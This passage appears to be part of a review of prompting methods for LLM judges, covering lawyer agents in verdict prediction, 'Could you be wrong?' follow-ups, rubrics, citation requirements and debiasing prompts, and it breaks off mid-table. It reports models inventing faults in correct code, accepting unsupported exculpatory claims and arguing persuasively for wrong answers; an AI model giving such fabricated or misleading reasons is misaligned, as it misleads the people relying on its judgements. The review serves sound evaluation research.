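The most detailed test of the lawyer version comes from Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Models that predict criminal verdicts usually read a description of the facts written from the prosecution's point of view, and they tend to convict. Jeong and Lee first have a model fill in a schema that records who acted, against whom, what they did and what they had in mind. The model then acts as judge and decides three questions in turn:

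1. **Offence.** Does the conduct meet the definition of a crime?
2. **Unlawfulness.** Was it unjustified, or was it, for example, self-defence?
3. **Culpability.** Can the person be held responsible, or were they, for example, insane?

At each step the judge gives a first finding, and the same model, prompted as a defence lawyer, challenges it. The lawyer may write "No Objection" if the finding can't be faulted. The judge, instructed to adopt only points consistent with the facts, then reads the defence and decides again. If any of the three findings favours the defendant, the case ends in acquittal.

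The main comparison used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on Chinese criminal cases. A model had created the innocent cases by rewriting real ones to make the defendant innocent. In the table, the false-guilty rate is the share of innocent defendants convicted, and the false-not-guilty rate is the share of guilty defendants acquitted. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

| Prompt | False-guilty rate | False-not-guilty rate | Average of the two | d′ |
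|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.64% | 70.36% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Schema | 56.07% | 21.79% | 38.9% | 0.6 |
| Three steps | 17.86% | 78.21% | 48.0% | 0.1 |
| Schema and three steps | 53.21% | 3.93% | 28.6% | 1.7 |
| Schema, three steps and lawyer | 10.71% | 33.93% | 22.3% | 1.7 |

With the plain prompt, the model convicted 29.64% of innocent defendants and the same share of guilty ones, so it did no better than chance. The schema made the false-guilty rate much worse, as Jeong and Lee point out, but the average error fell by 11 points because the model could now tell some guilty defendants from innocent ones. The schema also greatly increased the model's tendency to convict. Combining it with the three steps made the model much better at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones, but increased its tendency to convict even further.

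Adding the lawyer lowered the average error by another six points, but only because it made the judge's threshold for convicting less extreme. The threshold (c) moved from −0.9, which means very ready to convict, to 0.4, which means somewhat reluctant. The judge's ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones (d′) barely changed, from 1.68 without the lawyer to 1.66 with it. An instruction to convict only when certain might have had the same effect, but Jeong and Lee did not test one.

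A threshold shift can still be useful. Suppose an accounts department has 1,000 expense files, 100 of them fraudulent, and the same error rates apply. The lawyer would cut false accusations from 479 to 96 and raise the number of missed frauds from 4 to 34. But if more than about 59% of the files were fraudulent, the lawyer would increase the total number of errors. Jeong and Lee accept the extra acquittals on principle, because a false conviction is irreversible whereas a false acquittal can be corrected.

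A gentler lawyer produced a false-guilty rate of 31.07% on these cases. The reported accuracy score implies a false-not-guilty rate of about 7%. The average of the two rates is about 19%, which is lower than with the full-strength lawyer.

### The lawyer compared with a generic critic

To test whether any second opinion would have helped, Jeong and Lee replaced the lawyer with a generic critic that was not told to look for reasonable doubt. They ran this version, and one with neither role, on the same cases and on a second set that also used artificial innocent cases. Each cell gives the false-guilty rate, then the false-not-guilty rate, with their average in brackets.

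| Version | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| With lawyer | 10.71%, 33.93% (22.3%) | 23.20%, 21.60% (22.4%) |
| With generic critic | 55.71%, 5.71% (30.7%) | 56.40%, 2.00% (29.2%) |
| With neither | 27.86%, 37.14% (32.5%) | 38.80%, 2.00% (20.4%) |

With the generic critic, the system convicted more than half of the innocent defendants in both sets. This fits the finding by Lord and colleagues that a specific request to consider the opposite works better than a general request to be unbiased.

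The comparison with the version that has neither role is less favourable to the lawyer. On the second set, removing the lawyer lowered the average error from 22.4% to 20.4%. Jeong and Lee write that the lawyer "shifts where the decision boundary sits". On the first set the lawyer reduced both kinds of error, which shifting the boundary alone can't do. But the version with neither role also did much worse on that set than the earlier prompt with the schema and three steps, which had no lawyer either. Other details of the set-up evidently matter, so the lawyer's effect on discrimination is hard to isolate.

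### Real acquittals

Artificial cases with innocent defendants can be easy to spot. In one, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, then locks her in the room so that no one can come in and hurt her. Jeong and Lee therefore collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts, 2,121 of them acquittals. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Method | False-guilty rate | False-not-guilty rate | Average |
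|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on artificial innocent cases | 82.93% | 50.12% | 66.5% |
| Schema and three steps | 84.49% | 9.99% | 47.2% |
| Generic critic (Self-Refine) | 86.28% | 2.87% | 44.6% |
| Debate between copies of the model | 42.95% | 5.34% | 24.1% |
| Schema, three steps and lawyer | 16.69% | 31.29% | 24.0% |

The paper's headline result is that the false-guilty rate fell from 82.93% to 16.69%. This exaggerates the lawyer's effect, because the baseline is a fine-tuned model that did worse than chance on these cases. The schema and three steps are a fairer baseline. Compared with them, the lawyer halved the average error and raised d′ from 0.3 to 1.5, so this time the judge became much better at telling the two groups apart. The debate had the same average error as the lawyer, with more false convictions and fewer false acquittals.

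Some of the improvement may come from how the case descriptions are written. In one example printed in the paper, the victim was physically stronger, had "a more aggressive nature" and punched first, and the defendant grappled with him to restrain him. The description reads more like a court's reasons for acquitting than a prosecutor's charge. A lawyer prompt would help a model identify such mitigating details, but an expense file with an accusation at the top might not contain any.

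Other models benefited less consistently. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lawyer raised the false-guilty rate on the real cases from 36.73% to 46.39%, but lowered the false-not-guilty rate from 45.08% to 19.05%. With Gemma-2-9B, the false-guilty rate fell from 90.19% to 29.89% while the false-not-guilty rate rose from 1.16% to 36.10%, which is mainly a shift in the model's threshold for convicting. The false-guilty rate hardly changed for GPT-4.1-mini, from 59.71% to 58.46%, and fell from 76.75% to 61.95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Jeong and Lee don't give false-not-guilty rates for these two models.

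### "Could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried a much simpler prompt, asking ChatGPT-4o "Could you be wrong?" after it had answered a question. Hills ran each of the paper's three examples more than ten times, with qualitatively similar results. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gave comparable answers.

In the first example, the model had to assign each of 14 words to Sara or John. It gave "home", "children" and the other family words to Sara, and "salary", "career" and the other work words to John. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it said it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

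The second example was a multiple-choice question about who was most likely to have "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", which researchers had invented to test whether models would admit ignorance. The model chose a healthcare worker with a family history of the disorder, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was one of the options. After the follow-up question, it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. It also identified a second disease, made up by Hills, as fictional, so the model probably hadn't just read about the first one.

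The third example was the "too much choice effect", the idea that people with more options are less satisfied or fail to choose. The model described the effect and a famous experiment with jam, but left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of almost zero. When asked the follow-up question, it mentioned the failed replications and the possibility of publication bias.

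So the models had relevant knowledge that their first answers did not use. In the Sara and John example, this was partly because Hills's prompt forbade any additional text. The more serious limitation is that Hills chose questions whose first answers had a known flaw. "Yes, I could be wrong" is true of almost any answer, and the paper doesn't report error rates or test whether the models would have found equally convincing faults in correct answers. A test on the expense file would need to ask the question after both correct and incorrect verdicts, then count how many changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

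Hills also cites an experiment in which people made an estimate, considered why it might be wrong and made another. The gain in accuracy came from combining the two estimates, so the result doesn't support accepting a model's second answer alone.

### Whether models invent excuses

The main objection to all these prompts is that a model asked for mitigating factors will supply some whether or not they exist. If so, the prompts would help guilty contractors as much as innocent ones.

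Models can argue for almost anything. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told seven models to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The models refused 13.2% of the time on average, and GPT-5.1 refused 0.1% of the time. Knowing the right answer made little difference to the refusal rate, which was 13.5% on questions the models got right and 11.6% on questions they got wrong. A fluent defence of the contractor is therefore very weak evidence that a good defence exists.

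These arguments also persuaded the models that wrote them. In a fresh session, each model answered the question again and, if it was right, read its own argument for a wrong option without being told who had written it. The models then abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, or 30.4% when told that the argument was its own. Across models and conditions, the rate was 20.9% for elementary mathematics and 74.7% for professional law, which is closer to a disputed expense claim. However, the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The experiment also did not test whether arguments for the right answer would correct wrong ones, so it could show only the harm that opposing arguments do.

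A lawyer who may write "No Objection" is under less pressure to invent something. Jeong and Lee don't report how often the lawyer wrote this for guilty defendants, which would be very informative. They asked police investigators to rate its arguments in 50 of the Korean cases, and the average score for factual grounding was 4.86 out of 5. That is reassuring about outright fabrication, but they don't give separate scores for guilty and innocent defendants, and a weak excuse can still be faithful to the facts.

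One case in the paper's appendix shows how an unsupported claim can get through. After a quarrel over gambling, a 76-year-old man came back with a knife and wounded the defendant. Somebody took the knife away, and the defendant knelt on the man's neck for about ten minutes until the police arrived. The man died. The judge first found this excessive. The lawyer replied that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had no other safe way to restrain him. Only the first point is in the file, but the judge accepted both and found the act justified. The judge had been told to adopt only points "consistent with the facts", which allows claims that the facts neither support nor contradict.

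Wrongly excused cases are easier to count than invented excuses. On the Korean cases, Qwen-2.5-7B with the lawyer acquitted 404 of the 1,291 guilty defendants, compared with 129 when it used only the schema and three steps. Invented excuses can't explain all 404. The judge made 370 of these acquittals at the offence step, and in about 68% of those it reasoned that the conduct was a crime but gave the opposite label. Among the rest, Jeong and Lee describe assault cases in which the judge gave too much credit to claims of self-defence after a mutual fight, and fraud cases in which it accepted an unsupported denial of intent. The error in the fraud cases is the more worrying one for the expense file, since almost anyone accused of padding their expenses can say it was a mistake.

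The most lopsided result came from adding the lawyer to the model already fine-tuned to recognise innocence, which then acquitted 99.6% of guilty defendants in the second set of artificial cases. The lawyer compensates for a judge's tendency to convict too readily, but it can make the verdicts of a judge without that tendency much less accurate.

The best count of invented reasons comes from code review, although the prompts there ask for faults instead of excuses. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether short programs met their requirements. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one data set when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when the prompt asked it to explain and fix any fault. The verdict still came first in that last prompt, so the request alone seems to have made the model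 stricter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed a smaller effect, with its rejection rate rising from 26.2% to 36.0%.

All of the rejected programs were correct, so none of the 4,190 reasons the five models gave for rejecting them was sound. In about 48% of these reasons, the models claimed a vague logic error, and in 14% they cited a requirement that was not in the task. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes the same problem and proposes prompts that no longer require a fix.

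*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied model critics that could either agree with another model's answer or object to it. In every pairing of models, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they fabricated objections to right ones. This suggests that models invent faults or excuses largely because prompts require them.

No published experiment appears to test the objection directly by asking for mitigating factors in files that contain none and counting how many the model invents. A researcher could easily do this by writing expense files with zero, one or three facts in the contractor's favour, then using each of the four requests with and without permission to answer "none". The researcher could then count the invented facts to judge how reliable each request is, and check whether those facts affected the verdicts.

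Until somebody does this, a sensible precaution is to have the judge assess the receipts before it reads a defence. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested a similar idea on ten judges that assess answers to questions about images and other media. Plausible explanations had led them to accept wrong answers. Making them answer the question themselves before judging raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to decide conservatively raised it by 25%. However, the conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowered another's by 1.0.

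## Requiring every dimension to be assessed and every claim to cite evidence

Asking for a defence pushes the judge towards the contractor's side, but two other common requirements don't name a side. Forced coverage makes the judge assess every dimension on a fixed list, such as missing receipts, duplicate claims and business purpose. An evidence requirement makes it support every claim with a passage from the file. Many prompts include both, but they prevent different mistakes.

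### What forced coverage can't prevent

Suppose the judge sees the accusation at the top of the expense file, notices the two restaurant bills and stops there. Forced coverage would make it go on to the taxi fares and the client's letter, but it could still interpret each item in light of its suspicion. It could write that the missing receipt points to an invented fare, that the bills point to a double claim, and that the letter is suspiciously convenient. The manager would then see three findings that all come from one suspicion.

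Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects ratings of separate qualities. One of the main reasons for scoring several dimensions is that independent errors partly cancel in the average. A halo effect undermines this because it pushes the scores in the same direction. If a judge's suspicion lowers every score by one point, the average also falls by one point, however many dimensions there are.

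*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in six of the cheaper models as they scored practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on five competencies. Halo was the average correlation between a model's five scores, after statistical adjustment for essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty. The median was 0.31 when a model gave all five scores in one call and 0.16 when it scored each competency in a separate call. Five scores are worth roughly 2.2 independent ones at the higher correlation and 3.0 at the lower, by the formula for correlated reports given earlier.

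This was an unplanned follow-up, so it needs repeating. Human raters have the same problem. On two sets of English essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two trained human raters. None of these prompts contained an accusation. Separate calls stop one score from influencing the next, but if every call includes the reviewer's note, the note can still influence all five scores.

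*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the judgement on one criterion changes with the other criteria on the list, even though the text is the same. The main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore present one criterion at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, also warns that judges may ignore anything the rubric leaves out. If an accounts department leaves "reliability of the earlier review" off its list of dimensions, the judge may assess the five listed dimensions carefully without questioning the accusation.

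### What an evidence requirement can't prevent

Requiring evidence helps because even a simple program can check a quotation by searching the file for the quoted words. If the judge claims that the restaurant was closed that evening, it has to quote a passage that supports the claim. If it invented the closure, the file will contain no such passage.

However, a judge can quote accurately and still choose its quotations unfairly. In the earlier example, the client's letter cancelled out the two restaurant bills, which left a 50% chance of fraud. A judge that cites only the bills gets 75%, and checking its quotations would not reveal the error.

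One way to make this harder is to require a passage against each claim as well as one for it. For the expense file, the completed table might look like this:

| Dimension | Claim | Source passage | Contrary passage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing receipts | One taxi fare has no receipt | The expense list includes the fare, but there is no matching receipt | None found | Supported, but weak evidence of fraud |
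| Duplicate claims | The contractor claimed one dinner twice | Two restaurant bills with the same date | The client's letter: the contractor hosted two groups that evening | Contradicted |
| Business purpose | The dinners were for work | The client's letter | None found | Supported by one source |
| Earlier review | The contractor committed fraud | "Flagged as fraudulent by a previous reviewer" | The client's letter explains the two bills | Unverified |

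The last row shows why a quotation isn't enough. The accusation really is in the file, so the claim would pass the program's check, but the quoted words show only that a reviewer flagged the file. Marking the claim "unverified" records the difference. The prompt also needs a rule that the judge may not use an unverified claim as a premise in another row, for example to dismiss the client's letter. (If the department knows how accurate its reviewers are, it can still give the flag some weight at the end.)

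The requirement to cite contrary passages is the hardest part to enforce. A program can check that a quotation appears in the file, but someone has to reread the file to confirm an answer of "none found".

### Locking the notes before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues tested a method that gives the judge a list of dimensions to assess, requires citations and fixes the order of work. They used a new set of 1,000 summaries and five small open models as judges. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document and could choose one or call a tie. They report 1,000 verdicts for each combination of judge, prompt and label condition.

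In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries, which paraphrased each other. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software that extracts sentences from the document, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one summary in each of these pairs. Since the summaries were about equally good, a tie was usually the right answer. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92.

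The researchers compared three protocols:

- **Free judgement.** The judge chooses the better summary and briefly explains why.
- **Fixed criteria.** The prompt also tells the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Proof-Before-Preference.** The judge writes notes on each of those criteria and cites a passage for every note, without giving a verdict. The notes are then locked, meaning that the judge may not change them. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

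The table gives the averages for the five judges, calculated from the paper's counts. Each cell shows how often the judges chose the first summary, then how often they called a tie.

| Labels | Free judgement | Fixed criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Blind) | 51%, 0% | 14%, 76% | 5%, 89% |
| True (Truth) | 92%, 0% | 79%, 14% | 6%, 89% |
| Reversed (Flip) | 86%, 0% | 78%, 14% | 6%, 89% |
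| Empty badge (Placebo) | 76%, 0% | 58%, 16% | 6%, 89% |

In the fifth condition, Reveal-After, the judge gave a verdict with reversed labels and then learned the true ones. It changed its verdict 81% of the time with free judgement, 80% with fixed criteria and 14% with Proof-Before-Preference.

Labels changed the verdicts greatly under the first two protocols and hardly at all under the third. Without labels, fixed criteria improved on free judgement by letting the judges recognise most of the ties. Once labels were added, they missed most of those ties. When they did pick a winner with true labels, they chose the first summary 92% of the time, the same rate as with free judgement.

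Tapwal and colleagues' results suggest that fixed criteria don't protect judges from the influence of labels. With fixed criteria, true labels moved 55 to 71 percentage points of verdicts towards the first summary, compared with 29 to 49 points under free judgement. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the criteria make judges more susceptible to labels, but the comparison is uneven. Free judgement already chose the first summary about half the time without labels, so its share could rise by only about 50 points.

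### What the labels did

If the judges preferred whichever summary carried the "language model" label, reversing the labels should have moved them to the second summary, but they still overwhelmingly chose the first. Even the empty badge moved four of the five judges towards the first summary and Qwen2.5-7B towards the second. The paper also reports the shift in free judgement under reversed labels inconsistently. Its raw counts show movement towards the first summary, while its breakdown of the same shifts shows movement towards the second. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding labels affected the judges' choices, but not that the judges followed what the labels meant.

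The Reveal-After results have a similar problem. Under free judgement, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose the first summary every time, whether the labels were reversed or true. If only the labels mattered, correcting them should have changed nothing, but Mistral-7B changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr-7B changed 82%. Perhaps they treated the correction as a sign that their first answer was wrong, as Claude Haiku 4.5 may have done when asked whether it was sure of its T-shirt price.

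The researchers also compared explanations in cases where reversed labels had not changed the verdict. They counted an explanation as aligned with the label if its wording was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other. About 43% of explanations were aligned for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% for the other three models. These figures are hard to interpret, because even an explanation that ignored the labels would be slightly closer to one description or the other.

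### A measure that ignores the size of the effect

The paper's main measure of label anchoring compares each label condition with Blind:

label anchoring = T / (T + A + E)

T is the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, A is the rise in the share for the other summary, and E is the rise in the share of ties. A share that falls counts as zero. The result is the fraction of the movement that went in the label's direction, which helps distinguish a shift toward the label from general instability.

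But the measure doesn't reflect how many verdicts the label moved. Suppose a label moves 3% of verdicts from ties to the favoured summary and nothing else changes. T is 3 and both A and E are 0, so the measure is 3/3, or 1.00, the same as if the label had moved half of all verdicts. The table compares this hypothetical case with three real ones under true labels.

| Case | Towards the label (T) | Away from it (A) | Into ties (E) | Label anchoring |
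|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical label that moves 3% | 3.0 points | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, free judgement | 29.0 points | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed criteria | 58.3 points | 4.2 points | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Proof-Before-Preference | 1.0 point | 0.3 points | 0 | 0.77 |

By this measure, the last judge looks nearly as anchored as the one above it, although the label moved its verdicts by one percentage point, compared with 58 for the other judge. Readers need the absolute shift, T on its own, to see how well Proof-Before-Preference worked. Tapwal and colleagues report it too, but less prominently.

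Like overall accuracy, though, the absolute shift misses changes that offset each other. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the totals barely differed between reversed and true labels, yet correcting the labels changed between 5% and 22% of individual verdicts. Counting harmful and helpful flips would show these changes, but it requires pairs where the better summary is known.

### Whether Proof-Before-Preference only produces ties

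The lack of such pairs is the experiment's biggest weakness. A judge that answered "tie" every time would have had no label anchoring and would have agreed with the two human checkers on more than nine pairs in ten. Proof-Before-Preference came close to doing that, calling ties in 82% to 94% of cases. The researchers also compared unequal summaries, and the judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to extracted sentences, but those results aren't broken down by protocol. The locked notes may therefore still make small judges unable to see real differences.

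Two tests with altered summaries have the same limitation. In one, the researchers padded a summary with redundant text, which moved verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 points under free judgement, 9 to 14 under fixed criteria, and at most 2 under Proof-Before-Preference. Conciseness was one of the four fixed criteria, so the padding should have counted against the summary, but naming the dimension evidently didn't make the judges apply it. In the other test, rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects.

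The output format may explain this. The printed prompt for fixed criteria instructs the judge to evaluate along the four criteria, but its output format puts the verdict before the explanation and has no space for notes on each criterion. The judge therefore has nowhere to do the assessment before giving its verdict. Proof-Before-Preference requires the judge to write notes on each criterion first.

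Locking the notes prevents the judge from rewriting them to suit a verdict, but it can't guarantee that they are fair, because the labels were still in the prompt when the judge wrote them.

### A rubric on its own

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias in judges that choose between two answers. One was a rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning), each scored from 1 to 5. The judge gave its verdict separately and could choose the second answer even if it scored the first higher on every criterion.

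The table shows how often four of the strategies agreed with the reference verdicts on two sets of answer pairs. The 400 pairs from MT-Bench come with people's recorded preferences, and in the roughly 200 pairs from LLMBar, the worse answer is superficially appealing. The combined strategy asks for the rubric and step-by-step reasoning, runs the prompt a second time with the order of the answers swapped, and calls a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

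| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0%, 83.5% | 66.0%, 84.0% | 66.2%, 83.5% | 65.5%, 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0%, 74.0% | 60.0%, 74.0% | 65.2%, 87.0% | 69.5%, 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0%, 73.4% | 64.0%, 71.9% | 65.4%, 76.4% | 65.7%, 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0%, 66.5% | 67.2%, 58.5% | 66.0%, 70.5% | 69.5%, 53.5% |
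| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 82.0% | 65.5%, 83.0% | 71.0%, 81.0% |
| Calls per verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On MT-Bench, the rubric changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With 400 pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least four or five points, so a small benefit is possible. On LLMBar, the rubric lowered Llama's agreement by eight points. Perhaps criteria such as clarity and completeness gave this model more reasons to prefer the superficially attractive answer.

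The combined strategy did best on MT-Bench, but some of the gain probably comes from ties. People called 24% of those pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error, and Llama scored 13 points lower with the combined strategy. Ties can't explain the improvement in Claude Sonnet 4, because it called fewer ties with the combined strategy than with the plain prompt. Reasoning alone, without a rubric, produced much of that improvement.

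The combined strategy cost about $0.001 per verdict with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, yet Gemini did slightly better on MT-Bench. Llama was free on the service that Soumik used. A rubric by itself needs only one call, but it brought little benefit.

Better agreement with people also didn't mean less bias. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a scale from −1 to 1, this preference was 0.68 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.73 with the combined strategy. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025 on models that are now old, and none included an accusation or an earlier verdict, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about how a rubric would affect a judge that has read the reviewer's note.

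### Strict prompts and lost differences

Requiring a judge to cite evidence can bias another judge that reads the result, because models favour text that looks well sourced. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave three judges 200 pairs of answers to questions that require facts from more than one source. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one also displayed source titles, citation markers and repeated evidence. GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. The judges almost never preferred the plain answer.

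The source names seem to have mattered more than the evidence. Answers with only source labels added still won 59%, 28% and 10% of comparisons respectively, while answers with only the text of the evidence added never won. A second model that reviews the expense judge's table might therefore rate it highly because it contains passages, without checking whether they support the claims.

The researchers then wrote increasingly strict prompts telling the judges to ignore such formatting. These worked as intended on equal pairs, where the strictest prompts led all three judges to call a tie almost every time. On pairs where one answer was plainly wrong, the judges still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time. (The detailed figures in the paper, from 93% to 98%, come from the two-step method described below, not from the strictest prompt.)

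The damage appeared on 100 subtler pairs, in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but the one with the citation display left out a necessary step in its support. Two annotators independently preferred the fully supported answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. The table shows how often each judge did so. Nearly all of the remaining verdicts were ties.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
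|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation formatting unless it adds something of substance | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, then use genuine support to break ties | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie whenever the final answers match | 2% | 11% | 15% |
| Two steps: notes first, then a verdict from the notes | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The collapse in the fourth row is expected because that prompt requires a tie even when the support differs. The third row is more informative because its prompt explicitly allowed the judge to prefer the better-supported answer, but Claude and DeepSeek still called ties in 28.5% and 21% of cases. They seem to have discounted real support along with its presentation. GPT-5.5 showed almost no loss, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model.

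On these pairs the plain prompt was nearly perfect, so the strict prompts could only do harm. The strict prompts help on equal pairs. Someone who tested a strict prompt only on equal pairs and obvious errors would conclude that it did no harm. With expense files, the equivalent harm would be that a judge still catches a forged bill but no longer distinguishes a fully documented claim from one with a gap in its documents.

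The two-step method avoided most of this loss. In the first call, a model rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields, leaving out source names and formatting. The fields include the final answer, the supporting facts, the links between them, missing support and unsupported claims. In the second call, a judge compares only the records. Accuracy also recovered in two smaller open models, which chose the better-supported answer in 96.5% and 98.5% of cases.

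The method used about four times as many tokens as a single call and cost between 5.3 and 5.9 times as much, or roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the first call already does part of the judging when it fills in the field for missing support. If it records that one answer lacks a step, the second call's task is easy. The high success rates therefore don't show how much the separate verdict contributed.

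### The list, the citations or the order

The list of dimensions seems to help least. It brought no reliable gain in Soumik's comparison and didn't protect against the effect of labels in Tapwal and colleagues' experiment. In the criminal cases studied by Jeong and Lee, a schema raised wrongful convictions from about 30% to 56%. Citations are useful to someone auditing the verdict, but they don't reliably change it. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, a checklist that made an agentic judge cite evidence cut harmful flips only from 18% to 16%.

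Writing the notes before the verdict looks more promising, though the results conflict. Proof-Before-Preference and the two-step method both use this order, and both did well. But Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a reasoning prompt that also required evidence on each criterion before the score, and it made GPT-4.1's anchoring worse on the one summary they tested. Sadhu and colleagues likewise found that most of their models revised their conclusions less often when first required to say whether a new fact weakened the case.

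The results may conflict because only the two successful methods required the verdict to come from the notes, either by instructing the model to do so or by including nothing else in the second call. In the two unsuccessful experiments, the model wrote its assessment first but could then give any verdict. If this explanation is right, writing the assessment first helps only when it limits what the judge can use to reach its verdict.

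Nobody has tested this directly. Proof-Before-Preference introduces the citations, the order and the lock together, and the two-step method also removes the source names. Eight versions of a prompt would separate the effects of the main parts by covering every combination of with or without a list of dimensions, with or without citations, and with the verdict before or after the notes. A ninth version could pass the finished notes to a new call without the file. The test would need clearly honest and clearly fraudulent files, some with correct labels and some with false ones, so that a judge could not score well by refusing to decide.

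## Warning the model about bias, or hiding the cue

Lists, citations and locked notes all leave the reviewer's accusation in the prompt. A designer can instead warn the judge about the accusation or hide it. The five main ways to do this differ in what the designer or the model has to know in advance.

| Approach | Example for the expense file | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Take care not to be biased." | The model can work out which bias threatens it and how far to correct |
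| Order to ignore a named cue | "Disregard the previous reviewer's flag." | The designer knows which cue will appear and that it is worthless, and the model can judge as if it had not read it |
| Self-audit | "Look for anything that may have misled you." | The model can recognise a misleading cue, or its effect on a verdict |
| Automatic rewrite | A model rewords the prompt before the judge reads it | The rewriting model can tell a cue from evidence |
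| Removal | A program leaves out all reviewers' notes | The designer knows where cues appear and that the judge doesn't need them |

A general warning fits any prompt, but the model still has to find the problem itself. Removing the accusation does not depend on the model doing this, though it fails if the accusation also appears somewhere unexpected, such as the subject line of an email in the file.

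### General warnings and self-help in 2024

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs*, compared several of these remedies in a framework called BiasBuster. In one test, the model played an admissions officer and answered either "would you admit this student?" or "would you reject this student?" after reading each student's profile. The wording should not affect who gets in. Each cell gives the share of students admitted under the first question, then under the second.

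| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5%, 52.0% | 37.5%, 78.0% | 0.2%, 0.0% |
| General warning | 55.5%, 52.0% | 36.0%, 83.0% | 2.0%, 7.8% |
| Example of a mistake to avoid | 44.5%, 35.0% | 42.5%, 83.5% | 99.6%, 100% |
| Self-help | 43.5%, 51.5% | 27.0%, 28.0% | 46.2%, 39.5% |

The general warning, "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias," nearly eliminated GPT-3.5's gap but widened GPT-4's from 40.5 to 47 points. In self-help, the model rewrote the question so that it wouldn't bias a reviewer, then answered the new version. This almost eliminated GPT-4's gap. The example of a mistake reduced Llama-2-7B's gap to only 0.4 points, but only because the model admitted nearly everyone.

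Self-help could not rewrite an anchor that came from the model's own earlier decisions in the same conversation, so Echterhoff and colleagues showed each model all the students and its decisions and let it revise them. GPT-4 changed 17.5% of its decisions and Llama-2-13B changed 52.1%, which looks more like inconsistency than correction.

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (2024) found similarly modest gains from prompt remedies on medical questions. Biased prompts lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10% to 26%, and three remedies recovered a little of that loss.

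### Misleading prompts in radiology

Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Biased Prompt Effects on Large Language Model Accuracy for Radiology Board-style Examination Questions*, tested newer models. Ten models answered 200 text questions and 200 questions with images, each with four possible answers. The researchers compared a plain prompt with three misleading ones:

- **Authority.** The prompt includes a confident statement that sounds like an expert's.
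- **Complexity.** The prompt suggests that the more sophisticated answer is preferable.
- **Anchoring.** The prompt draws attention to a misleading fact.

The table gives average accuracy. The figures for misleading prompts with images come from *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news story by the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal.

| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
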